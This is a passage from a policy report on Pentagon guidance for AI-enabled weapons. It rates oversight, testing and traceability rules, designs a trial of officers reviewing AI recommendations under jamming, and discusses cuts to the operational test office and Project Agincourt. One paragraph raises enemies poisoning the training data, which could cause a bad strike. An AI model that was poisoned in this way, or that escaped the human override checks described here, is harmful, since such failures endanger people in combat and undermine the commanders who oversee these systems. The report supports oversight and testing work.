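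The buyers would find plenty of principles on human oversight but no fixed point at which anyone checks that they are followed. The pathway does not require an oversight plan, or require anyone to verify before development starts that a person will be technically able to override the system. An office could add such a check, but it would still comply without one. This hardly matters for the flight planner, because an officer can compare the route with the fuel, weight and weather.

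The explicit rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, and buyers who overlook that guidance may fall back on tests designed for conventional software. Traceability is rated partial because the rules do not clearly require a record that links each release to its training data and model. Without that record, investigators might be unable to tell after a bad strike whether an enemy had poisoned the data.

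These ratings apply to documents, not to the performance of any system in service. One analyst assigned them all, and Lugo and Davis looked only at the planning phase. Another expert might reasonably rate some of the guidance on human oversight "absent", because the core pathway has no document for it. Lugo and Davis propose a special route for AI within the pathway, with required content for each planning document. That route would be a natural place to set a maximum age for evidence.

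### What a trial of human review would measure

The directive requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, tests of resistance to cyber attack, and new tests after software changes. It requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no pass mark. But the under secretary for research must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the Pentagon may have numbers it has not published.

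A trial of human review under jamming could use a real headquarters and a simulated battle. Officers would review a stream of recommendations, a few of which contained errors planted by the testers. The testers would run the trial once with clear links, once with partial jamming and once with severe jamming. Partial jamming should have a separate run because soldiers in the Army's exercise in Colorado often mistook it for a technical fault.

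| Measure | What to count | A figure that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence delivered | Recommendations whose image arrived before the officer decided | Images that arrived eventually |
| Review time | Minutes between the evidence appearing and the decision, including the shortest reviews | The average alone |
| Errors caught | Planted errors that officers rejected | The share of all recommendations that were correct |
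| Aborts obeyed | Abort orders after which the weapon turned away in time | Abort orders sent |

The testers also have to count correct recommendations that officers rejected or approved too late, because an officer who rejects everything will catch all the planted errors but let every rocket launcher escape.

Good results for each link can hide a poor result for the whole chain. Suppose separate tests find that a late image arrives in time in 80 per cent of cases, that officers who see it order an abort in 80 per cent, and that the munition receives and obeys the order in 90 per cent. If the failures are independent, the attack stops in

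0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 58 per cent of cases

The figure is 80 per cent if the failures always occur together, for instance because one jammer degrades everything at once, and 50 per cent if they never overlap. Only a test of the complete chain can show which figure is correct.

The trial also has to be large enough to detect a drop in performance. Suppose officers catch 80 per cent of planted errors with clear links and the testers want to detect a fall to 60 per cent under jamming. To meet the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall), they need about 82 planted errors in each condition. If one recommendation in 20 contains an error, each condition requires 1,640 recommendations, or 82 hours of work at three minutes each.

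Aborts need many repetitions too. If a munition aborts when ordered in all 60 trials, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, they need about 300 trials without a failure. Testers can run most of these in simulation, with some live flights to check that the simulated radio behaves like the real one. In other runs, they should cut the link after approval and record whether the weapon follows the default its commander chose.

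Test offices have published more about methods than about results. In 2024, the Pentagon's AI office issued guidance on measuring AI performance under different operating conditions, and that December the operational test office issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Public accounts of the Army's jamming exercise and the Air Force's planning trials do not include the four measures above.

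### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether new weapons worked in realistic conditions. The services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes, evaluates the results and reports to Congress and the defence secretary.

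In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff by about half, from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Reed called the decision reckless.

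The defence of the cuts has some merit, because duplicate reviews take time and a drone design can be out of date before a year-long test ends. The services also kept their own testers, but those testers belong to organisations that want the weapon, which is the conflict of interest Congress had tried to avoid. Evaluating human review also requires specialists in statistics, software and human behaviour, and an office half the size can assign fewer of them.

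In 2026 the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The Senate's draft bill would give the office the additional job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. According to the Arms Control Association, both proposals concern the same budget year.

Responsibility for some of the testing may also move. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate's draft would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests, but the House version has no such provision.

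Putting testers and users together could shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but it also puts them under the same deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule that has the command starting work by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

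That schedule leaves room for a trial of human review. Testing three conditions at 82 hours each would take 246 hours of reviewing, which five officers could finish in just over a week. Preparing the recommendations and the jamming would take longer, but the testers could reuse most of that work each time a supplier changed the software.
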